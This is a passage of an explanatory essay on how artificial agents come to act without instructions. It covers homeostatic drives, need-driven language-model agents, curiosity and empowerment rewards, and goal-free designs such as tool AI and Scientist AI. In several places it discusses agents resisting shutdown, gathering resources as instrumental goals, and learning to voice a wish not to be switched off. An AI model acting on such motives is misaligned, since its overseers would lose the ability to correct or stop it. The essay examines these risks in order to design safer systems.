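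Keramati and Gutkin gave a simulated agent the same problem. After the cue, it could start warming up or do nothing. Doing nothing led to a larger deviation from normal temperature later, and therefore to more punishment, so the agent learned to warm up. Hull's theory couldn't explain this, because warming up at a normal temperature increases the drive at first. A robot with this kind of reward might charge its battery beyond the usual level because a power cut is due in an hour. An observer who saw only the battery gauge would think it was acting for no reason.

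An agent can't learn everything about its needs from experience, because it may not survive its first empty battery. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent that started 30 units from its set point and knew nothing about the effects of its actions never went more than 40 units away in a million steps. It could move only one unit at a time, received a small punishment for each step in the wrong direction, and could always turn back, whereas a robot with a flat battery far from its charger cannot.

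### When the estimate is wrong

A meal takes time to digest, but animals find food rewarding as soon as they taste it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much the food will reduce the shortage, and calculates the reward from this estimate. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to their mouths but not one that delivered it straight to their stomachs, because the reward came from the sensation in the mouth. When both routes supplied water, the animals stopped after the same total amount, whichever way it arrived, because the water in their bodies ended the thirst.

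The same separation could cause trouble in a robot. If its program calculates the reward when the robot touches the charging contacts, the robot will still earn the reward at a charger with no power, but its battery won't fill. The drive will stay high, and the robot may keep docking with the dead charger until its program corrects its estimate of the reward.

Extra rewards can also stop an agent from resting. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus *T* for tasty food, regardless of how the food affects the shortage. If the drive is the square of the gap, the agent behaves as though its set point had risen by *T*/(2*K*), where *K* is the nutrition in each portion. With a bonus of 20 and portions of 2 units, it overshoots by 5 units. A designer who relies on satiation to limit a machine therefore has to make sure that nothing else rewards the same activity.

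A shortage can also restrain a machine that is already busy. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulate agents, such as drones, that search for a hidden target. As the battery runs down or the mission runs long, a component called the motivational gate adds a growing penalty for wasteful behavior. The penalty shrinks once the agent uses its resources more steadily. In the simulations, the full system learned faster and navigated more safely than standard methods, but it has several other new components, so the improvement can't all be due to the gate. The researchers assigned the search, and the shortage influenced only how the agents carried it out.

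### Switching too often

Most machines with drives have several, and an obvious rule, serving the drive with the largest gap, can be disastrous. Suppose a robot gets electricity at one end of a corridor and cooling water at the other, ten steps apart. Every step raises both gaps by 1, and a step spent charging or taking on water also lowers the relevant gap by 6.

The robot arrives at the tap with a water gap of 23 and a charge gap of 20. After one step of taking on water, the gaps are 18 and 21, so the robot leaves for the charger. It walks for ten steps, charges for one, and walks back because the water gap is now larger. Each round trip takes 22 steps, which add 22 to each gap, while the robot removes only 6 from each. Both gaps therefore grow by 16 per trip until the robot breaks down, even though it has unlimited supplies of everything it needs.

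A robot that stays until it has closed the gap does much better. It settles into visits of five steps and round trips of 30, and neither gap ever exceeds 25. Many household thermostats use a related method. One set to 20°C might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off around 20.

Staying until a need is fully satisfied can be dangerous if another need becomes urgent. Psi theory therefore gives the current activity an advantage, called the selection threshold, which is the margin by which a rival must exceed it to take over. With a margin of 15, the robot in the corridor would soon stay for at least six steps per visit, unless the gap closed earlier, and both gaps would shrink. A very large margin would leave the robot charging while it overheated, and a very small one would bring back the pacing. In Psi theory, the threshold can change with urgency,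 so an agent can be harder to distract at some times than others.

Psi agents also consider their chance of success. If an agent multiplies the strength of each urge by the chance of satisfying it, an urge of 80 with a 20% chance scores 16 and loses to an urge of 40 with a 90% chance, which scores 36. Such an agent can also take opportunities, such as stopping at a charger on the way to the tap.

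An agent trained on Keramati and Gutkin's reward might not need a separate rule against pacing. If it leaves the tap after one step, *D* stays high throughout the long walk, so an agent that looks far enough ahead can learn to stay longer. But if it discounts the future too steeply, it may not take a ten-step walk into account.

### Desires for language models

A language model already associates hunger with eating and loneliness with calling a friend, so a designer who uses one doesn't have to teach it what satisfies each need. The program only has to keep track of the needs. In *Simulating Human-Like Daily Activities with Desire-Driven Autonomy*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such an agent, D2A, to simulate a person's day at home. It has eleven desires, ranging from bodily needs to social and personal ones, each with a score from 0 to 10. The scores fall by random amounts over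 time. At each step, the program puts the scores into words, and the language model proposes several activities and picks the one that best fits the desires.

Nobody gives D2A a task. It chooses activities based on its desires, but it acts only when the simulator calls the model, which happens at every step. Wang and colleagues found that its simulated days were more rational and more like a person's than those of other language-model agents.

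Researchers in this field often aim to make agents resemble people. *CitySim* (2025) describes a simulated city whose residents have changing levels of hunger, energy, safety and social satisfaction. The language model GPT-4o rated the results for human likeness on a five-point scale and scored them above those of simpler simulations, where residents were more likely to repeat themselves or have implausibly long breakfasts. Such ratings can show that needs make a simulated life more believable, but not whether the resulting activity would be useful.

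Mikeda and Goertzel have a more basic objection to D2A, that its desires "remain text-prompted rather than grounded in persistent need deficits". If a prompt contains the fixed sentence "You are hungry", the sentence remains after the agent has eaten, so it can't end the meal or bring about the next one. But D2A's program keeps numerical scores from step to step and changes them.

The objection is stronger when applied to how the scores affect behavior. In Keramati and Gutkin's agent, a fixed formula determines the reward from the size of the gap. In D2A, a score of 2 becomes a phrase in the prompt, and its effect depends on how the model responds to that phrase, so a larger gap may not have a larger influence.

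### Needs for a conversation

Mikeda and Goertzel's alternative, which they published in June 2026, descends from Psi theory and MicroPsi. They replace bodily needs with ones that suit a conversation: competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. Each has a target band, since they don't want an agent that tries to nurture people as much as possible forever. For each need, the program calculates an urge:

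*uᵢ* = *ωᵢ* × *φᵢ*(*tᵢ* − *nᵢ*)

Here *tᵢ* is the target, *nᵢ* the current level and *ωᵢ* the importance of the need. The function *φᵢ* can stay low for small gaps and rise steeply for large ones, so a slight shortage has almost no effect.

The agent then chooses a type of action, such as clarifying, empathizing or staying silent, before the language model writes any words. For each goal, it takes the geometric mean of the scores for the considerations in favor of an action, so that a strength in one respect doesn't hide a serious weakness in another. Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for competence and 0.1 for care, while another scores 0.5 for both. Both have an ordinary average of 0.5, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The agent then multiplies the score by a number between 0 and 1 to account for objections, so a strong enough objection can rule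 an action out.

When the situation is urgent, the agent gives more weight to a quick response to its most pressing need, and otherwise to a slower comparison of all its goals. In one of Mikeda and Goertzel's examples, a meditation student arrives in distress, which raises the agent's needs for nurturing, affinity and competence. The quick process favors expressing sympathy, and the slower one adds a breathing exercise afterward. The agent expresses sympathy and then offers the exercise. In other cases staying silent may score highest, and the program then has a record of why the agent said nothing.

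The paper reports no experiments and states that it doesn't describe a complete implemented system. Such a system would also have trouble measuring the shortage. A voltmeter can read a battery's charge, but a program has to infer from a conversation whether somebody feels cared for, and a wrong estimate could make it act on a shortage that doesn't exist.

As described, the cycle begins with the user's message, so even a large unmet need wouldn't make this agent start a conversation. A small program could change that by updating the needs between messages and calling the language model when an urge grew large enough. It would use very little computing power and would give a chatbot something like a cat's growing hunger.

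*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes a similar division of labor, with names borrowed from Freud. A drive, the "id", would determine whether an agent continues a pursuit, gives it lower priority, drops it or switches to another, depending on changes in the agent and its surroundings. A language model, the "ego", would work out how to carry out the pursuit.

### Are shortages enough?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Values and Behavior* that homeostatic signals can't provide a stable basis for long-term behavior. In their view, these signals are mainly reactive and don't help settle conflicts between aspirations such as achievement and pleasure.

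The first objection is too strong, since the rats whose bodies warmed up before the alcohol were responding to a predicted shortage. The second is partly right. The distance formula can settle conflicts between any variables that have set points, but for achievement, somebody would have to decide how much is enough. Keramati and Gutkin say that, for the same reason, their theory doesn't yet cover social rewards or the appeal of novelty.

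ValuePlanner, a household agent built by Zhang and colleagues, has seven values: bodily security, an orderly home, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment. Each simulated personality gives them different fixed weights. A language model proposes a sequence of results to achieve, such as a full cup or a tidy table, and a critic, also based on a language model, suggests improvements. A conventional planning program then works out the individual actions. After each success, the agent reconsiders the rest of its plan.

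The researchers tested ValuePlanner in a simulated home with five personalities, running each once from a rested and fed state and once from an exhausted and hungry one. They also ran D2A and three general-purpose methods for planning with language models. A language model scored how much value each agent gained, given that agent's personality. The table includes versions of ValuePlanner with parts removed.

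| Agent | Average value gained | Standard deviation or similar spread |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 3.03 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 5.09 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 5.69 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 4.88 |
| ValuePlanner, no critic | 12.42 | 4.71 |
| ValuePlanner, two rounds of criticism | 14.61 | 6.90 |
| ValuePlanner, four rounds of criticism | 17.08 | 7.15 |
| ValuePlanner, plan not reconsidered | 18.30 | 7.94 |

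Without its critic, ValuePlanner did barely better than D2A. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from improving the plan several times before acting on it, which a need-based agent could also do. The comparison also doesn't test whether shortages are enough, because Zhang and colleagues gave D2A the same seven values to make the comparison fair.

ValuePlanner used about 16 different types of action per run, compared with 10 for D2A, but its behavior didn't clearly match its assigned personality any better. When a language model inferred each agent's priorities from its actions, the match with the agent's actual priorities was 0.80 for ValuePlanner, 0.75 for D2A and 0.81 for ReAct, which had gained the least value. Thirteen people who compared pairs of runs largely agreed with the language model about which had gained more value, which gives the scoring some support.

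ValuePlanner also still uses shortages. It tracks energy and fullness, and when Zhang and colleagues gave it an ambitious personality but started it off exhausted, it slept before pursuing any achievement. When it started in a neutral state, its behavior depended on its personality; a pleasure-seeker chose leisure and a steward chose to clean.

The agent tries to gain as much weighted value as it can, and the values have no set points, so no level of cleanliness counts as enough. Zhang and colleagues saw that such an agent might go on cleaning a clean table, so their scoring gives less and less credit for similar actions. This discourages repetition but gives the agent no reason to rest, because it can still gain value by cleaning a different surface.

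## How can a machine choose goals when it lacks nothing?

A cat that has just eaten may still climb into an empty box, but a robot driven only by unmet needs has no reason to do anything like that once they are met. Designers who want it to stay active after that often use intrinsic motivation, which can base rewards on how wrong the agent's predictions are, how fast they improve, how much an observation changes its beliefs, or how many different results it could bring about.

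### Surprise as a reward

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for its own prediction errors. The program learns to predict what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the distance between the prediction *ŝ* and the actual observation *s*:

*r*ₜ = ‖*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ − *s*ₜ₊₁‖²

A robot pushing a cup off a table for the first time predicts the result badly, so it receives a large reward. By the twentieth cup it predicts well and receives little, so it tries something else.

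The method fails when something stays unpredictable. Schmidhuber's example was a television showing white noise. Learning cannot reduce the prediction error, so the agent can stay in front of the screen indefinitely. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues write in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that leaves moving in a breeze could trap the agent in the same way.

They had the agent predict only what its actions affect or what could affect it. One neural network takes two successive images and identifies the action the agent took between them. To do this, it learns to reduce each image to a set of numbers, called features. Moving leaves don't help identify the action, so the features need not include them. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and the agent's reward is the error in that prediction.

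Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, where the agent could move forward, left or right, or do nothing. From the hardest starting point, about 350 steps from the goal, an agent without curiosity never reached the goal. The curious agent reached it in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since they ran each method three times. From an easier starting point, the curious agent still did well when white noise covered 40% of its view, whereas an agent that tried to predict every pixel struggled.

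An agent trained on Super Mario Bros. with surprise as its only reward got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. The researchers suggest it learned this because dying limits the agent to a small, familiar part of the game, where its predictions are already good. Staying alive had become an instrumental goal. The agent got no further partly because crossing one pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

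Ignoring what the agent can't affect doesn't help if the agent controls the source of the noise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) covers curious agents in many environments, including Atari games and virtual mazes. In one maze, the researchers added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the picture at random. The agent then took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

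### What happens when the learning stops?

Schmidhuber soon suggested rewarding the fall in the error instead. The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed this idea, called learning progress, for robots. If *e* is the average error on an activity over some period, the reward is:

*r*ₜ = *e*ₜ₋₁ − *e*ₜ

Suppose a robot can watch a noisy screen, roll a ball it already understands, or stack blocks. The table shows its errors and the reward each method would give.

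| Activity | Earlier error | Latest error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rolling the ball | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching noise because it can never learn to predict it. Rewarding learning progress instead leads the agent to activities it can get better at, such as stacking blocks. In a 2007 experiment, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with objects it could bite or bat and another robot that responded to its sounds. The dog tracked its progress on different kinds of activity and mostly chose the one where it was improving fastest. It moved from simple activities to more complex ones without anyone setting the order.

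Once the block-stacking error stops falling, the learning-progress reward is zero for all three activities. The robot then has no more reason to act than the indifferent robot did.

The total reward is also limited from the start. Adding up the reward from every period gives:

(*e*₀ − *e*₁) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂) + … + (*e*ₙ₋₁ − *e*ₙ) = *e*₀ − *e*ₙ

Block stacking started at 0.6, so it can provide at most 0.6 of reward in total. The reward can last longer if the world keeps changing, for example because other agents in it are also learning. An agent that forgets a skill can also earn the reward again by relearning it.

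Prediction error also runs out if there is no noise, and Pathak and colleagues saw something like this with an agent that played Mario. Without further training, the agent covered an average distance of about 319 in the game's third level. After more training there with curiosity as the only reward, it covered about 98. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict much of what came before it. With almost no reward to learn from, its behavior gradually got worse, which they compare to boredom. A machine that runs out of reward while still learning may therefore lose skills rather than simply come to rest.

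Learning progress is also hard to measure. A robot that fails at random will sometimes appear to improve. Averaging over more attempts reduces this error but makes the robot slower to notice real progress. The robot may also make no progress on a very difficult activity for a long time, so it could abandon the activity just before its first success.

### Settling a question

An agent that represents its uncertainty as probabilities can compute how much an observation changes its beliefs. This quantity is called information gain. If *p*(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation and *p*′(*h*) is its probability afterward, the reward is:

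*r* = Σₕ *p*′(*h*) × log₂(*p*′(*h*)/*p*(*h*))

Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a button controls a lamp and that it does nothing. By pressing the button, the agent settles the question and gains one bit of information. It gains nothing by pressing it again. It also gains nothing by tossing a coin it knows to be fair, although it can't predict the result, because neither heads nor tails would change its beliefs about the coin. A noisy television stops being attractive for the same reason once the agent is sure that the picture is random.

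The agent can also estimate the gain before it acts. If a second coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, tossing it once provides an average of 0.31 bits of information about which it is. Pressing the untested button is better because it provides one bit. By contrast, an agent rewarded for learning progress usually has to try an activity for a while before it can tell whether the activity is worth continuing.

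Information gain can run out as well. The agent has one bit of uncertainty about the button and one about the second coin, so it can expect to gain at most two bits from them, however long it experiments. The formula also doesn't measure whether a fact matters, so counting the tiles on a roof may score higher than finding out whether the roof leaks.

Calculating the reward means keeping a probability for every hypothesis, which is impractical in a complicated world, so researchers use approximations. Pathak and colleagues compared their method with one of these, VIME, in the Doom maze, from the easier starting point. VIME averaged 46% of the maximum score and theirs averaged 100%. But the two methods used different learning algorithms, and the figures for VIME came from another team, so the comparison doesn't show that prediction error is the better reward in general.

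### Keeping options open

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure that doesn't depend on learning, which they called empowerment. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensations, in the sense in which engineers measure the capacity of a telephone line:

*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

The mutual information, *I*, measures how much the later sensor reading *S*′ reveals about the action *A* the agent took in situation *s*. The formula uses the mix of actions that makes *I* as large as possible. In a world without noise, this maximum is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent could bring about, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains.

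Suppose a robot on a grid can step in four directions or stay put, and its sensors report its position. From the middle of a room it can reach five positions in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three positions, or 1.6 bits. In a locked cupboard, every action leaves it in the same place, so its empowerment is zero. In two steps, it can reach 13 positions from the middle (3.7 bits) and six from the corner (2.6 bits).

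A robot that always moves towards higher empowerment will therefore leave the corner, but it may stop in the middle of the room. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, emphasizes that the measure covers only what the agent could do, and that the action probabilities used to calculate it aren't the ones the agent acts on. A robot with five options gets no extra empowerment from using any of them. It keeps acting only while it can find a situation with more options, such as by fetching a key that opens another room. Tools and resources, which other agents might pursue as instrumental goals, come close to being its final goal.

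Pure noise on a television doesn't attract such an agent, because the agent's actions don't determine the picture. But a remote control with 100 distinct channels would offer log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, far more than the room does. The measure can also miss real influence. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so pushing it doesn't count.

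A designer can thus build in preferences by choosing the agent's sensors. The mathematical definition in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this explicit by including a sensor that selects which parts of the future the agent tries to control. A robot might rearrange the furniture if its sensor covers the whole house, but it has no reason to if the sensor covers only its own arm. Empowerment also takes a lot of computation, since an agent with five actions has almost ten million possible sequences of ten steps.

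### Would an agent that avoids surprise sit in the dark?

Some theories of the brain say almost the opposite of Schmidhuber's early proposal, that organisms act to *reduce* surprise. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is the most ambitious. Here the surprise of an observation *o* for an agent with a model *m* of the world is:

Surprise = −log₂ *p*(*o* | *m*)

Free energy is a quantity that is never lower than this surprise, and an organism can use it when it can't calculate surprise directly. An obvious objection is that an agent that only avoids surprise should find an empty dark room, where nothing happens, and stay there. People and animals don't do this, and many explore.

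*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. A dark room always looks the same, but an agent that expects a lively environment will still find it surprising.

Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among eight street scenes. Each look at a dark room has a surprise of 6.6 bits, and each look at the street only about 3, so the agent should leave the room. A cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 99% has a surprise of about 0.01 bits per look, so it should stay. Friston points out that such animals exist.

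This answers the objection mathematically, but the agent now leaves because of the 1%. Friston says evolution gives organisms the prior beliefs that define what is surprising. Thornton thinks this makes the principle fit almost any behavior. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all built to minimize surprise but to assign probabilities differently. Each sees a pink blob. One crashes into a barrier trying to sharpen the blob's edge, another does nothing, and a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag to look at. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant and flees. Clark replies that selection would keep only robots with suitable models, though he isn't convinced that minimizing free energy explains every important feature of the survivors.

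In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone use hunger as an example. Somebody lying in the dark will get hungry, but could perfectly well predict the growing hunger and the death that follows. A thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can remove the prediction error by finding water or, more easily, by predicting that it won't drink. Preventing this requires some predictions that resist revision. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that organisms are born holding certain predictions about their bodies with high precision, which makes those predictions hard to overturn.

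A prediction functions as a preference if an agent can't easily revise it and acts to bring it about. Supporters of the theory come close to saying so. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* lists an aversion to dehydration among the prior beliefs that may be innate, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that "prior preferences" keep creatures out of the dark room. The reply therefore reintroduces built-in preferences. To make such a machine leave the room, an engineer would have to specify what it expects, much as other designers specify set points, or set up a selection process that does so.

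A second reply relies on curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimizes free energy over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world. It may go outside, accepting more surprise now to predict better later. They say a term for expected information gain follows from the mathematics and doesn't have to be added by hand.

Their claim depends on which formula one uses to extend free energy into the future. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who wrote this reply with Seth, showed that the extension they considered most natural discourages exploration. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that several formulas exist and propose testing which one best describes real behavior. Even with a formula that favors exploration, the information gain shrinks as the agent learns. Curiosity could get the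 agent out of the dark room, but wouldn't by itself keep it out once it had learned all it could about the house.

### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can also be curious about what it is able to do. Researchers call agents that invent goals for themselves and practice them autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". A typical one has a goal space, meaning a set of descriptions of possible results, such as every position on a table where a ball could end up. It picks a goal, tries to reach it, records what happened, and updates its estimate of how often it succeeds. It then favors goals where its success rate is changing:

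*LP*(*g*) = |*C*ₜ(*g*) − *C*ₜ₋₁(*g*)|

*C*(*g*) is the agent's competence at goal *g*, for example the share of recent attempts that succeeded. If a robot goes from opening a drawer in 6 of 20 attempts to 11 of 20, the drawer scores 0.25, the change in competence. Lifting a cup scores zero if the robot succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts both times, and so does an impossible goal. Many versions use the absolute value of the change so that the agent also returns to skills it is losing.

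Forestier, Portelas, Mollard and Oudeyer (2022) tested this approach on a real humanoid robot. It learned to use one object to control another, working a joystick to steer a toy robot that could push a ball. Failed attempts also helped, because the robot still learned how to move the ball to wherever it ended up.

A designer still has to supply the space of possible goals. In Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, a program searches for a new problem it can't yet solve, together with a change to itself that lets it solve that problem without losing earlier abilities. Most recent systems rely on a language model, which already contains many descriptions of things people try to do.

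Voyager (Wang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making things. Given what the agent was carrying, what was nearby and what it had achieved, the model proposed the next task. It then wrote code to carry the task out, revised the code after errors, and stored working code in a library of skills. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier language-model agents. When the developers replaced its choice of tasks with a random order, it found 93% fewer items. But Voyager chose its tasks to carry out a standing instruction in its prompt, which was to discover as many different things as possible.

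An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress can keep improving at pointless variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) addressed this by using learning progress to find tasks of suitable difficulty, and a language model to predict which of them people would find interestingly different from what the agent could already do. In simulated worlds, agents trained this way learned more than agents that used learning progress alone or picked tasks at random. The language model's predictions were based on human text, so part of the agent's curiosity came from people.

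An agent with thousands of goals can't practice each one often enough to measure its progress. In MAGELLAN (Gaven and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent learns to predict its own competence from the wording of a goal. Progress at growing one plant, for example, raises its estimate for similar plants it hasn't tried. Gaven and colleagues report that MAGELLAN was the only method they tested that let the agent master a large set of goals that changed during training.

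In all of these systems, a program runs a loop in which the agent picks one goal after another. Scores for progress, novelty and interest affect which goal it picks, but the loop runs even if every score is zero. An agent could stop only if its goals included doing nothing, or if a rule ended the loop when nothing was left to learn.

### Are language-model agents curious?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's language-model agents explore by sampling, not from curiosity. A model's parameters stay fixed while it works, so its way of predicting does not change. Increasing randomness, running several attempts in parallel or searching stored documents changes only what the model receives or how the program picks from its output.

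They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions and improves those predictions from what it currently observes. It must also choose actions partly because it expects to learn from them, and retain what it learns after the text it learned from has dropped out of its context window. For fully open-ended curiosity, they also require the agent to decide for itself what to investigate.

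Their example is an agent studying a new material. One version generates many varied hypotheses, tests them in an arbitrary order, and adds the failures to its prompt. A curious version works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then runs the experiment that would best distinguish between the hypotheses. It uses the result to choose the next experiment.

Voyager isn't curious by these standards. Its library of skills grows, but it doesn't score predictions about the world, so it can't choose actions for what they would teach it. Szeider's Gemini agent, which tried to predict its own next message, would also fail, because the first condition concerns the environment, not the model's output. Amayuelas and colleagues find better examples in WorldLLM and AutoDiscovery. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in plain language and gets all its reward from how well or badly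 they predict. In WorldLLM, rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding learning progress, because progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery measures how far an experiment on real data shifts a language model's belief in a hypothesis, which is a form of information gain. It uses that shift to decide what to explore next, though people still chose its datasets.

One objection is that a language model does learn while it works, since its predictions improve as evidence accumulates in the prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that the improvement doesn't determine which action the agent takes and is lost once the text is gone.

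The requirement that learning lasts seems too strict. A person who can't form lasting memories may still look around an unfamiliar room, and it would be odd to deny that this is curiosity. The definition also comes from within one tradition, since Schmidhuber is one of the paper's six authors. The word "sampling" can also mislead. Szeider's agents ran with very little randomness and still explored ant colonies and the Ship of Theseus, so their topics came mainly from training and the prompt.

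The condition about choosing actions in order to learn is the most relevant to whether an agent would start something on its own. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent prefers the more informative of several actions that are equally useful for the task, and whether that preference disappears when researchers disable the signal behind it. The test is hard to apply to a language model, which may have learned from text to run informative experiments without having a separate signal to disable. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that curiosity in such systems should be judged unproven rather than absent.

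The re-reading in Kozachek and Srivastava's invented office provides some evidence. A second reading rarely reveals much new, so an agent rewarded for learning progress or information gain would have moved on to other files and stopped when it ran out. Re-reading might have helped some of the smaller models recover details, but that does not easily explain 50 turns of the same actions.

### Is a novelty bonus really motivation?

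Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, doubt that even the reinforcement-learning methods give agents intrinsic motivation. In their view, a bonus for unfamiliar situations only gives an agent an incentive to find solutions with properties its designers want, whereas an intrinsically motivated agent would be interested in the task itself, or would change the task to make it more enjoyable. They connect such motivation to consciousness, which they think current systems lack.

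A bonus can make an agent explore a maze without any enjoyment. There is more reason to doubt that an agent still has a drive to explore after training. Pathak and colleagues trained their agent on Mario's first level with a curiosity reward, then ran it on other levels without further learning. It still made its way through part of the third level, although no reward was influencing its choices any more. It was following a habit of exploring stored in its parameters, rather than a drive. On the second level, which looks very different, the same agent made little progress until the researchers turned the curiosity reward back on and let it learn again.

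## Can a capable system be kept waiting for instructions?

A robot with a falling battery or a reward for curiosity acts without being asked. Some researchers instead want systems that are as capable as possible but let people decide what happens, mainly because a machine with no goals of its own would have no instrumental reason to resist being switched off or to gather resources.

### Advice without action

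In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), arguing that its researchers had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only displays them for him to follow when he drives.

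*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to the user, including what would probably happen along the way and which other actions would score well. Suppose someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, and the calculation finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, but a person reading a tool's report would reject it.

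The definitions differ only in the second step, so a tool AI leaves the user to make the final choice and carry it out, but it may still start work without being asked. A route planner that checks the traffic every morning and sends an unrequested warning is still a tool, because the driver decides whether to leave early.

Tools of this kind were already common in 2012. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, could answer aloud or display its best candidate answers with a score for each. A driver can check a suggested route at a glance, but someone using a tool for a ten-year research project would have to understand each new recommendation well enough to reject a bad one.

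### Dividing the work

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that maximizes a utility function. He proposed thinking of it as a collection of services, each with its own task. His essay *The Resource Frame*, which compares AI systems to domestic animals, outlines how such services could handle a large project using what he calls a structured agency architecture.

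Suppose a hospital wants to shorten waiting times. Some models would draft several plans, and others would look for problems in them, such as too many night shifts in a row. The managers would choose a plan or ask for changes. Separate programs would then carry out parts of it, such as booking staff for the next month within a fixed budget, while others measured the waiting times and reported back. Drexler would limit the authority and resources of the programs that act, but not their intelligence, because he thinks a smarter system is better in every role.

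The machines here can start work and persist within their assigned jobs, but they can't choose the overall plan. Each has only part of the hospital's goal of shorter waits, and none pursues the project from beginning to end.

Drexler points out that people already organize large projects this way, which is good evidence that the pattern can work. But managers sometimes approve reports they haven't read, and if models produce plans faster than anyone can examine them, managers may end up approving plans without really choosing between them. Drexler acknowledges that the pattern leaves some failures unaddressed, and he gives no detailed design. Parts of the pattern already exist, since developers often combine several models in one product, but a coding agent such as Codex combines much of the planning, choosing and doing in one loop.

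He also argues that the burden of proof is uneven. People who think dangerous autonomy is unavoidable have to show this for every sufficiently capable system, while he needs only one capable design that people can steer. He is right about what is possible, but his argument doesn't show whether companies would choose that design over a more autonomous one.

### A predictor without a preference

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals. One part generates theories to explain the available data, giving more weight to simple theories that fit well. The other takes a question and a possible answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. It keeps no memory from one question to the next.

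"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the range of actions open to a system. It argues that dangerous agency requires all three, so a designer can keep the intelligence and remove the goals. As a second safeguard, the paper's proposed system, Scientist AI, can only output probabilities.

By a goal they mean a preference for one outcome over another, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose a program predicts whether pumps will fail, and training penalizes it by −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to what actually happened. If 30% of pumps of some type fail, the program gets the lowest average penalty by answering 30%. Now suppose the developers double the penalty in cases where the pump failed. For a true failure rate *p*, the best answer becomes:

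*q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)

For these pumps that is 46%. Bengio and colleagues would say the first program has no goal. The second has a preference because its training treats the two outcomes unequally.

A language model can learn to imitate people's goals from its training text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes relabeling the training data to prevent this. The sentence "I don't want to be switched off" would become a record that a particular person wrote those words on a particular date. The system would then learn to explain why someone wrote them rather than to write them itself.

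Their other main requirement is that training never rewards the system for what its answers bring about. It learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers can enter only a later version's training, as ordinary observations. Under these conditions they prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped, before any training, by how well they meet the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

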